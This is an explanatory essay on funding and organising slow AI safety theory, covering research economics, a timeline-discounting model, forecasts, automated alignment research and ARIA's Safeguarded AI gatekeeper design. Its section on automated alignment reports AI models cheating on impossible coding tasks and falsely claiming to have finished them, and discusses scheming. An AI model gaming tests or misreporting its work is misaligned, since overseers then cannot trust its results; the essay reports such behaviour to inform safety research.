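# How to fund and organise AI safety research that takes years to pay off

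## What long-horizon safety research is and why it is hard to fund

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce the harm that AI systems cause when companies develop and deploy them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes roughly this definition but notes that people in the field often use the term more narrowly. Much of the work deals with existing systems, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or training it to refuse harmful requests. Other researchers work on mathematical theories of learning, agency and oversight, which may take years to become usable and may never become a product.

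Most of this theory concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even in situations nobody tested. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that funds outside researchers, distinguishes the problem of designing AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions from the problem of stopping systems that do.

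Long-horizon research is research whose main benefit comes several years after the money is spent. Translation is the work of turning a result into something people use in practice, in this case to build, test or regulate AI systems. Some research is hard to translate because, even if it succeeds, it has no obvious product, customer or first user. A mission-driven institute is a research organisation that exists to reach a stated practical goal rather than to advance a discipline in general. Long-horizon research puts such an institute in an awkward position, because the institute raises money by pointing to its goal and may then have little of practical use to show for a long time.

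### Four lines of research

According to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, formal work on the dangers of advanced AI began in the 2000s, when researchers took up tools from decision theory and Bayesian statistics. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, Soares (2016) explained the need for theory by imagining people who learned to fly before they understood calculus or celestial mechanics. They could improve their aircraft by trial and error for decades without learning how to navigate in space. Four lines of theoretical work serve as examples throughout.

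**Agent foundations** studies how an intelligent agent should reason and make decisions. According to *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025), the field's topics include bounded rationality (deciding well with limited computing power) and embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world it is part of). Researchers hope to find definitions precise enough to state what it would mean for a very capable system to be aligned.

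**Singular learning theory** applies algebraic geometry to statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The number of parameters is a poor measure of these models' complexity, and the theory provides a better one. Safety researchers want to use the theory to track what a network learns during training.

**The theory of scalable oversight** concerns how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. This was one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that turned philosophical worries into technical questions, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Theorists try to prove that honesty is the winning strategy under stated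 conditions.

**Heuristic arguments** are formal explanations, less strict than proofs, of why a neural network behaves as it does. Researchers would like software to find these explanations automatically, so that they could estimate how likely a network is to do something extreme on inputs too rare for ordinary testing to find.

### Late, hard to capture, hard to see

People who call this research "long-term" often run together three separate properties.

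Long-horizon safety research takes years to produce results. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) compares it with quantum gravity, which physicists have studied for nearly a century, but adds that physicists can wait for an answer, whereas safety research may be needed before a particular advance in AI. Its value therefore depends partly on how soon that advance arrives.

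Whoever pays cannot capture the payoff. If a foundation pays for a proof about debate, every AI developer in the world can read it.

Long-horizon safety research gives few reliable signs of progress before it produces results. In alignment, even what counts as evidence is unsettled. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a series of essays in which Nora Ammann treats both this and how to measure progress as open questions.

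A project can have any one of these properties without the other two. A new medicine may take more than a decade to reach patients, but a patent lets the company keep much of the return, and clinical trials produce results at set stages. A nonprofit that publishes a good test for dangerous abilities in AI models earns nothing when developers adopt it, but they can adopt it within weeks, and anyone can see whether it works. A trading firm that looks for a pattern in prices may have nothing to show for months, but if it finds one, it can profit the next day and keep the pattern secret.

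These properties call for different remedies. Patient money helps with a late payoff but not with results that leak to competitors. A grantmaker who wants no financial return can accept those leaks, but still has to decide in year three whether to continue funding the work. Agent foundations has all three properties in a strong form. Progress in singular learning theory is somewhat easier to judge, since researchers can test its predictions on existing networks. Work on debate produces proofs that other mathematicians can check, though a correct proof may still rest on assumptions that no real system meets.

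### Why markets undersupply it

The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow gave the standard account of why private companies spend too little on such research, Nelson in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Arrow three years later. Nelson argued that a company decides how much research to fund by what it can earn from the results, while society benefits from every use anyone makes of them. The company therefore spends well below the level that would be best for society. This gap is smaller for a company with many lines of business, because it can use more of the results itself. For example, DuPont's research on polymers led to nylon, and DuPont already operated in several of the industries that came to use it.

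In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons to expect that a competitive market would produce too little of it.

One reason this research is hard to fund is risk. Nobody can predict the output of research from its inputs, and investors who cannot pass a risk on to others tend to avoid it. Insurance helps little, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

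Research is also hard to fund because information is hard to own. A buyer can copy it at almost no cost and then compete with the seller. Arrow imagined a test showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits from the finding, as does every inventor who then studies related metals, but no workable patent law could charge them all. Information is also awkward to sell because a buyer can't tell what it is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay.

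The last reason, increasing returns in use, is that a discovery costs the same to make whether one person uses it or a million do. Charging more than it costs to share the discovery therefore excludes people who would have benefited. This is a serious drawback for a safety technique, since the public has an interest in every developer adopting it.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are used only in further research. Buyers can only guess what a finding will be worth to some later, unknown project, and they are likely to guess too low.

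His model also implies a bias against large advances, even where an inventor can charge for every use. Suppose that a competitive industry makes a product at a unit cost of 10, and that at a price of *p* buyers take 13 − *p* units. If an invention cuts the cost to 8, the inventor can charge a royalty of 2 per unit. The price stays at 10, and the inventor collects the entire gain. If the invention cuts the cost to 1, the most profitable royalty is 6, the price falls to 7, and buyers keep part of the benefit. In general, an inventor can collect all the benefit that a modest improvement actually brings, but only part of the benefit of a radical one.

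Nelson later found this kind of account inadequate. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that both early papers had treated uncertainty too much like a gamble with known odds, when in many real cases nobody had imagined the course events took. He also objected to explaining universities as a repair for failed markets. Companies doing a job badly does not explain why another institution does it well. The market-failure argument is therefore a reason for someone other than a profit-seeking company to pay for basic research, but it does not settle where the researchers should work.

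*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the economic argument to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and he recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion. In his analysis, developers have good reason to do some safety work, such as reducing "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact, because customers want a reliable product. But work on rare catastrophes does not dependably give them an advantage over competitors.

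For exploratory safety research, Trout pointed to spillovers and fixed upfront costs. Spillovers are benefits that reach people who did not pay, and economists find them more often with intangible assets such as algorithms. The costs are a problem because a developer must pay for the whole search before it has anything to use, however few of its models end up using the result, while a competitor can wait and read the paper. Trout excluded much safety research from the argument, including refinements of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Developers have paid for those refinements themselves.

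This is a reasonable inference from general features of research, though Trout did not measure the size of the shortfall. He cited a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have more or much more priority, but the survey measured opinion and did not separate slow theory from other safety work. He proposed that an insurer owned jointly by the developers could fund research that benefits them all, but conceded that insurers would not pay for speculative new techniques with no bearing on their customers' existing products. That would exclude much of agent foundations.

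### Is alignment theory "use-inspired"?

If companies will not pay, a government or a foundation has to decide what sort of research it is being asked to support. Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, argued against the usual division of research into basic and applied, which had shaped American science policy since Vannevar Bush's report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He instead classified research by whether the researchers seek fundamental understanding and, separately, whether they have a use in mind. The physicist Niels Bohr is his example of a researcher who sought only understanding, and Thomas Edison is his example of one who sought only use. Louis Pasteur studied microorganisms both to understand them and to solve practical problems of disease, and Stokes called work like his use-inspired basic research.

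Pasteur's quadrant attracts anyone who has to justify theory to a funder with a practical goal, and people often treat it as the best of Stokes's four quadrants. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) showed that this is a misreading. Stokes did not rank the quadrants, and being able to describe a use for a project does not make it more valuable. In a less famous diagram, he drew pure and applied research each advancing on its own path, with links in both directions through Pasteur's quadrant.

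*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Stokes's idea to AI safety. It proposes that the use guiding theorists should be the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose in a given setting. Nuclear engineers can make such arguments because they can build on nuclear physics. The essay argues that nobody can yet make one for sufficiently advanced AI because there is no comparable science.

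If motive is enough to make research "use-inspired", alignment theory belongs in Pasteur's category, including agent foundations, whose researchers set out to address the risks of advanced AI. But motive is a weak test for funders, because the work itself may not reveal it. In a discussion of the post *Defining alignment research*, one participant classed work on neural networks done purely out of interest as basic science. Another replied that, by that definition, you could read everything by Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, and still not know whether he did alignment research.

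A stricter test is whether practice can correct the theory. Pasteur had actual diseases to study. Nelson gives the example of William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, whose semiconductor amplifier worked, but not in the way they had predicted, so Shockley went back to the physics. Work on present-day networks can provide this kind of correction for singular learning theory and heuristic arguments, and at least partly for debate. Agent foundations mostly can't be corrected this way, because the systems it is about may not exist yet. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* describes it as remote from current applications and written in a language that applied scientists largely cannot follow, and calls for people to translate it. Agent foundations has a practical aim, as Pasteur's work did, but for now its working conditions are closer to Bohr's, with little practical feedback. A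 funder who expects it to respond to practical problems as quickly as use-inspired research elsewhere will probably be disappointed.

### Who hosts the work

Arrow concluded that the government, or some other agency not run for profit, would have to finance research. He observed that universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research, and thought that institutes funded by industry, government and philanthropy could play a larger part.

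Today's options also include two specialised forms, the milestone programme and the focused research organisation (FRO). In a milestone programme, further money depends on results that the funder and researchers agree in advance. An FRO is a nonprofit with a full-time team and a fixed lifetime, set up to remove one technical bottleneck. The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of host, but many organisations combine several. Whoever can decline to renew the grant may also have more say over the agenda than the person who formally sets it.

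| Host | Who usually pays | Who usually sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone programme | A government agency, sometimes a foundation | A programme director, who designs the programme, picks the teams and can redirect or stop their work |
| FRO | Philanthropists or a government, for a fixed term | The founding team, which agrees the bottleneck with its funders at the start |
| Nonprofit institute | Foundations and individual donors | The institute's leaders, within any conditions on the grants |
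| University | Public research councils, foundations and the university itself | Individual professors, within what they can win grants for |
| Government body | Taxpayers | Officials and the body's research leaders, under a remit from ministers |
| Company | Investors and customers | Managers, who answer to the board and the owners |

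## How delay lowers the value of a result

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much to discount a slow project for the chance that the AI system it concerns will arrive before the project finishes.

Suppose that a result is worth *v* if developers are using it before some critical AI system arrives, and nothing if they are not. The project succeeds with probability *p*. Researchers need *d* years to find the result, and developers need a further *a* years to adopt it. Write *S*(*t*) for the chance that the critical system has still not arrived after *t* years. The project's expected value is then:

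*v* × *p* × *S*(*d* + *a*)

The simplest way to put a number on *S* is to assume a constant yearly risk: in any year that begins without the system, it has the same chance of arriving. If *m* is the median, the number of years after which the system is as likely as not to have arrived, then:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

A project's chance of finishing in time therefore halves with every *m* years it takes. One extra year lowers its expected value by about 21% when *m* is 3, and by about 3% when *m* is 24.

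The table compares a slow project with a fast one. The numbers are illustrative.

| Median arrival | Slow project in time (*d* = 5, *a* = 2) | Fast project in time (*d* = 1, *a* = 0.5) | How many times as much the slow result must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 3 years | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3.6 |
| *m* = 24 years | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.2 |

The last column holds only if both projects are equally likely to succeed. At *m* = 3, if the slower project is half as likely to succeed, its result must be worth about seven times as much as the faster project's.

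The benefit of faster research is limited because adoption would still take two years. At *m* = 3, tripling the speed of research would cut the slow project's research time from five years to 20 months and raise its chance of being in time from 0.20 to about 0.43. Even instant research would raise the chance only to 0.63. Whatever speeds up the research may also bring the critical system closer. If AI tools tripled the speed of safety research but also cut *m* from 3 years to 18 months, the chance would be 0.18, slightly below the original 0.20.

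### Which system, and how soon?

The right value of *m* depends on which event would make a result too late, and forecasters predict different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

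The group's view then changed sharply. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The update also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

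In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the November forecast was somewhat too confident. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

| Forecast | Event | Date given | Rough *m*, counted from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | 2 years |
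| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | 1 year |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 9 to 22 months |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 1 to 2 years |

These forecasts are much less favourable to slow research than *m* = 3. At *m* = 1, the slow project has less than a 1% chance of being in time and the fast one about 35%, so the slow result would have to be worth about 45 times as much as the fast one. At the other extreme, *m* = 24 would put the critical system in 2050, the median date leading AI researchers gave for roughly human-level AI in a survey cited in Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014).

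METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest single source for the November forecast. METR is an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is the frontier developer that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also surprised the forecasters. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large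 as the one they inferred from METR's report.

Naam argued for longer timelines in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. The data suggest that the tasks AI systems can complete in real work are much shorter than benchmarks and forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than a well-known scenario from the AI Futures Project had predicted. By contrast, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that most people had underestimated how fast it would be. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts.

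A funder can't settle this disagreement, but doesn't have to bet on one date. If a funder gives equal weight to *m* = 3 and *m* = 24, the slow project has a 0.51 chance of being in time and the fast one 0.83, so the slow result needs to be worth only 1.6 times as much as the fast one. The slow project gets most of its value from the possibility that AI takes decades, and short forecasts reduce that value only if they make this possibility less likely. Mowshowitz similarly advised against any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows or that fails if the crucial events come later.

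### Softer deadlines and partial results

The model probably penalises delay too much by treating arrival as a hard deadline. Companies will keep training new systems after the first critical one, and a late result may protect people from those. If a late result keeps 30% of its value, the slow project at *m* = 3 is worth 0.44 of *v* × *p* instead of 0.20, and its result must be worth 1.8 times as much as the fast one's instead of 3.6 times. A late result keeps this value only if the first system does not cause an irreversible catastrophe.

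Constant risk is also a simplifying assumption. It implies that the system has a real chance of arriving as soon as next month or as late as 20 years from now. If you are confident that it will arrive about three years from now, the fast project will almost certainly finish in time and the slow one almost certainly won't.

Partial results can add much more to a slow project's expected value when timelines are short. Suppose a project takes seven years, but 30% of its value becomes usable after three. Compared with having all the value arrive at year seven, this raises the expected value by nearly half at *m* = 3 and by about 4% at *m* = 24. Short timelines are therefore a reason to ask what a theoretical project could deliver halfway through, even if nobody expects it to finish.

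The founders of Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory, write in its launch post that they expect to apply some ideas from agent foundations and heuristic arguments to existing language models well before those fields reach their long-term goals. This is still a hope, and the founders note that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build AI at the largest scale.

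### Can AI systems finish the work?

Automated research, in which AI systems do much of the proving, coding or experimenting, could shorten *d* for theory. Resolution's founders think this may now be feasible. They point to rapid improvement in AI coding agents since late 2025 and to recent mathematical results, including the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances.

The founders also argue that theory makes automation more useful. AI systems can produce a great deal of research that looks like progress, and somebody has to find out which parts are real. Experiments help with this, and theory adds a second check, because researchers can derive predictions from it and test them in new experiments. They can then check an idea against both the mathematics and the data. The founders claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they add that their theories will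 be simplified, so even a formal proof would benefit from further testing. They also concede that AI systems are still worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system is "scheming", or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Two of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are also founders of Resolution, whose launch post cites the paper. Its objections therefore come partly from people who are trying to make automation work.

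The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps show that the next one is safe. At each step, researchers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. Some of the work behind this estimate, such as proving a theorem, is "crisp", meaning that experts can agree on whether it is correct. Other work is "fuzzy", and for some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically flawed.

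One such task is deciding what an experiment shows. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system a real chance to do serious harm to find out whether it would, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge how much they can learn from these about the behaviour they care about.

Combining evidence is also difficult, because errors in different papers may be connected. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that real evidence will lie between these cases, and that researchers may not notice some of the connections.

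Human researchers also make both kinds of mistake, but the paper gives several reasons to expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Copies of a model share the same blind spots. AI systems may make mistakes no person would make, produce more work than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

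Current models already give some cause for concern. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues argue that future errors will be harder to catch, and they propose experiments to test this but do not report any.

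Resolution is right that proofs are easier to check than most alignment research. But a correct proof can still rest on assumptions that no real system meets, so theory filters out bad deductions better than bad assumptions. Experiment, the second filter, works least well for agent foundations.

The dispute also affects the deadline. Bowkis and colleagues list learning theory and better oversight methods among the research that could make automation trustworthy. Such results may be especially valuable, but they need to be ready before developers hand alignment research over to AI systems, which could happen well before superintelligence arrives. Unfinished theory may still be useful then, because a precise definition or an open conjecture gives automated researchers a problem whose solution people might be able to check.

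### When to do the work

Researchers were already debating the timing of safety work when most of them expected AI to take decades. Ord assumed most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so they may work on the wrong problem, or on one that later researchers could solve more easily with better tools. He thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He recommended starting with work that improves the whole effort, such as choosing a better direction, training people and attracting more researchers.

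Ord argued for waiting but made an exception for research with "serial depth", in which each stage can start only after the one before is finished. Builders cannot start the tenth floor before the ninth, however many of them there are. This is the best reason to start slow theoretical work early, but Ord was less certain of it than of his other points, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. His case for waiting also assumes there is enough time. If *m* is one or two years, it may be too late to do the research after waiting, and a new training programme may not produce results in time either.

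Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether safety researchers should prepare for AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, or "later", 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that each extra unit of work adds less as the total grows. His first model compares the direct value of the two kinds of work by multiplying three ratios:

- **Likelihood:** how likely AI is to arrive soon compared with later. The median estimate was 0.22.
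- **Relevance:** how well today's researchers can target each problem. The median was 1.5 in favour of the soon problem.
- **Crowding:** how much more work the later problem will eventually receive. The median was 10.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable, even though AI was much less likely to arrive soon. In a second model, where work today attracts more work in future, extra work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. The inputs were guesses by a handful of colleagues, whose estimates of crowding alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, but that the models weakly supported putting more effort into the soon problem than it was getting.

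Slow projects also lose value to crowding. They pay off mainly if AI arrives late, and by then many other people will have had time to work on the same problem. Ord's point about serial depth is that a slow project is most valuable when its steps must be done in order, so those people could not catch up by working in parallel.

Funders and researchers may reasonably plan for different timelines. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It recommends that experienced people who can start direct work now focus on the earliest scenario, because skilled people are scarcer than money on a short timeline. For funders, it suggests scenarios closer to 2035, which leave time to build organisations and perhaps to pay for AI researchers. The note describes its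 methods as rough, and many of its inputs are guesses.

Other models concern when to spend the money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later* presents a model with six inputs: the starting capital, the return on investment, the median and spread of the research spending required, and the median and spread of the date of artificial general intelligence. The inputs don't include how long research takes, which is a serious omission for slow theoretical work. A funder who invests the money and waits may later be able to pay for a proof when too little time is left for researchers to find it.

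### Slowing AI development

Slower AI development could also provide more time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier developer that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. At full speed, half the computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety, and the company takes 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Halving the share for capability research delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 4.1 months. The delay is fairly short because the company's total computing power keeps growing and because research slows less than proportionally when its share is cut.

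The extra months matter most for safety work that needs little computing power. Gan assumed that half of the safety learning that happens at full speed would continue with no dedicated computing power. More chips cannot speed up that half, but slowing frontier AI development gives it more time to accumulate. Taking computing power from customers instead would give it no extra time, because every capability would still arrive on the same date. A drawback of slowing down is that people spend longer exposed to the risks of each generation of AI.

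These results describe a scenario and do not estimate the actual risk. Gan took the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and assumed the half share. Gan's example of learning that needs no dedicated computing power is what a company learns from studying its deployed models. Mathematical theory also needs little computing power, but it fits Gan's model less well because Gan assumes that safety knowledge reduces danger as soon as it accumulates, with no failed projects or adoption lag.

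With those lags included, a delay of 4.1 months helps a seven-year project only slightly. At *m* = 3, it raises the chance that the result arrives in time from 0.20 to 0.21. A longer slowdown that doubled *m* to 6 would raise that chance to 0.45, and would raise the fast project's chance from 0.71 to 0.84.

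## Programmes with milestones and organisations with an end date

Timeline forecasts can move by a year or more within a few months, so a funder has good reason to keep the power to change course. In an ARPA-style programme, one person holds much of that power and can redirect or stop the research. The founders of a focused research organisation leave themselves less room to change course, because they fix the goal at the start and expect to close the organisation after about five years.

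### How an ARPA programme works

ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, began in 1958 as a research funder for the US military and is now called DARPA. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) named two key elements of its model: a flexible administration, and programme directors with authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. Other parts of the US government have adopted the model in the last two decades, including the Department of Energy with ARPA-E. The British version is ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

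A director starts by writing a thesis that explains what capability the programme should create, why nobody is already creating it and what would count as success. The director then divides the problem into technical areas and invites proposals for each. Some teams compete on the same task, while others build parts that have to fit together. The teams report against milestones, and the director can expand a project, shrink it, redirect it to a different problem or end it.

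A programme of this kind differs from an ordinary research grant mainly in who makes the decisions and how often. With an ordinary grant, a panel of experts usually picks the projects and then leaves the researchers alone until the money runs out. Critics say that such panels discount novel ideas and that deciding by consensus rules out risky ones. DARPA's directors can choose projects without consulting outside reviewers. According to ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its directors do consult reviewers, but only to inform their choice, which they have to justify to colleagues.

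An unusual theory may benefit when its supporters need to convince one well-informed person instead of a committee. But they then depend on that person, who may change their mind or leave.

### Which problems suit it

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the model suits research that has a practical mission, concerns technologies at the bottom of their "S-curve", and belongs to a field where the existing system of innovation works badly. A technology on an S-curve improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures. Alignment theory seems to meet all three conditions, because it has a mission, it is immature, and companies have little reason to pay for it.

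Active management also requires a way to judge progress, which is harder to find in theoretical research. The most direct evidence on active management comes from *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), which used ARPA-E's internal data. The paper treated staff's choices as "real options", a term from finance for the right to change an investment later without having to decide now. Staff could abandon a project, or shorten, extend, cut or enlarge it. Staff used these options often, especially to change timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good.

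Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of similar final size. This suggests that staff had correctly identified the weaker projects, although the cuts themselves may have reduced output by disrupting teams. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management could make public research funding more productive if the funder also accepts high risk at the start.

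"Poor performance" is hard to identify in slow theoretical work. A director can see within months that an engineer's battery keeps failing its tests, but a mathematician with nothing to show after two years may be on the wrong track or close to a proof. A director who reacts mainly to bad news will tend to cut the project in either case. Short-term outputs are also a poor measure of research whose main benefit comes late, so the study cannot show whether ARPA-E's staff stopped projects that would have proved valuable after ten years.

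The broader evidence on the model is modest. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that the agency benefited from its director's leadership, its programme directors' authority and active project management. It also found clear signs of progress, measured partly by publications and patents, but said it was too early, and the budget too small, to expect the agency to have fully met its goals. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* notes that managers can quickly end a stalled project, and that failures are likely to be more common there than in the Department of Energy's less risky programmes. These sources deal with energy technology, so applying their findings to mathematics takes some guesswork.

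### Safeguarded AI and its gatekeeper

The best test of the model in AI safety is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59m in funding and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI reliable.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, started from a weakness in how companies test AI models. Testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. If they find a problem, they know there is one, but if they find none, they have learned little about the questions they didn't ask. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every situation in a defined family. If *I* is a set of plausible starting conditions and *p* is the highest acceptable risk, then:

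for every *C* in *I*, the probability of an unsafe outcome starting from *C* is at most *p*

He proposed to obtain this guarantee with a "gatekeeper", a workflow with three steps:

1. Experts, helped by AI systems, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. People then audit both.
2. A powerful AI system trains a controller for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid, and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
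3. A simple program, which people have already verified, checks the proof. The controller goes into use only if the proof passes.

Nobody has to trust the powerful system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the specification requires the controller to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. But the proof is about the mathematical model, so it protects people only as far as the model describes the world correctly. Dalrymple proposed to address this with the human audit and with continued monitoring after deployment, which would compare incoming data with the model.

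Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas, each meant to answer a particular doubt. The first, "scaffolding", was for people who thought nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. It included the mathematical theory, the software built on it and the interface for experts. The machine-learning area was for those who thought a provably safe system could never compete economically, and the applications area was for those who doubted anyone would use one. He wanted to finish with a demonstration in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

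He also had a political aim, and used a simplified game-theoretic model to show how the main players in AI could agree to use frontier systems only inside such workflows. They would need to expect the approach to work within 15 years and to earn more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

The plan was unusually lenient with theorists for a milestone programme. Each would start with one or two projects, but Dalrymple expected them to change problems as often as every month if what they learned justified it. He would judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. After early feedback that the programme needed to understand its users sooner, he moved the first applications call forward to immediately after the call for theory.

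### An £18m organisation

ARIA planned to give £18m, about 31% of the programme's budget, to a single organisation for the machine-learning work. It wanted to concentrate the work partly for security, because techniques for making AI meet any specification could also help someone whose specification was harmful. The theory would be public by default, but the machine-learning team would work in a secure environment and protect many of its inventions as trade secrets. In 2024, Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether the programme could find strong enough participants in the UK or attract them there.

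ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* invited individuals and existing organisations to express interest before the formal competition. It described ARIA's focus as fundamental research that could open up new approaches to safety and governance in 3 to 10 years.

The competition had two phases. In the first, which opened on 2 April 2025, ARIA offered £1m in total to up to five teams. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time people and 3.5 months to develop a full proposal. Teams could meet Dalrymple and the programme's scientific director, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at least twice. ARIA warned in the call that it might fund nobody in the second phase if no team gave it enough confidence.

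The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), followed on 25 June. By then ARIA had funded a handful of teams, but anyone could apply for the £18m. The conditions were demanding:

- **Legal form:** The host had to be a nonprofit based in the UK. ARIA excluded companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. They could create an affiliated nonprofit with its own board and legal structure.
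- **Governance:** The host needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing its technology served humanity. Applicants also had to explain how they would make features such as nonprofit status as hard as possible to change.
- **Security:** It needed "world-class cybersecurity", with serious protection against leaks of model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, and of specific algorithmic ideas.
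- **Outside money:** Other funders had to promise at least £3.6m, or 20% of the grant, on condition that ARIA awarded it. Applicants also needed a plan for long-term independence from ARIA.

ARIA allowed applications of up to 50 pages, with up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation and up to 10 for five about the research. The emphasis on the organisation makes sense for an institution that might hold dangerous technology, but it meant that a research team had to design a small institution before knowing whether its application would succeed.

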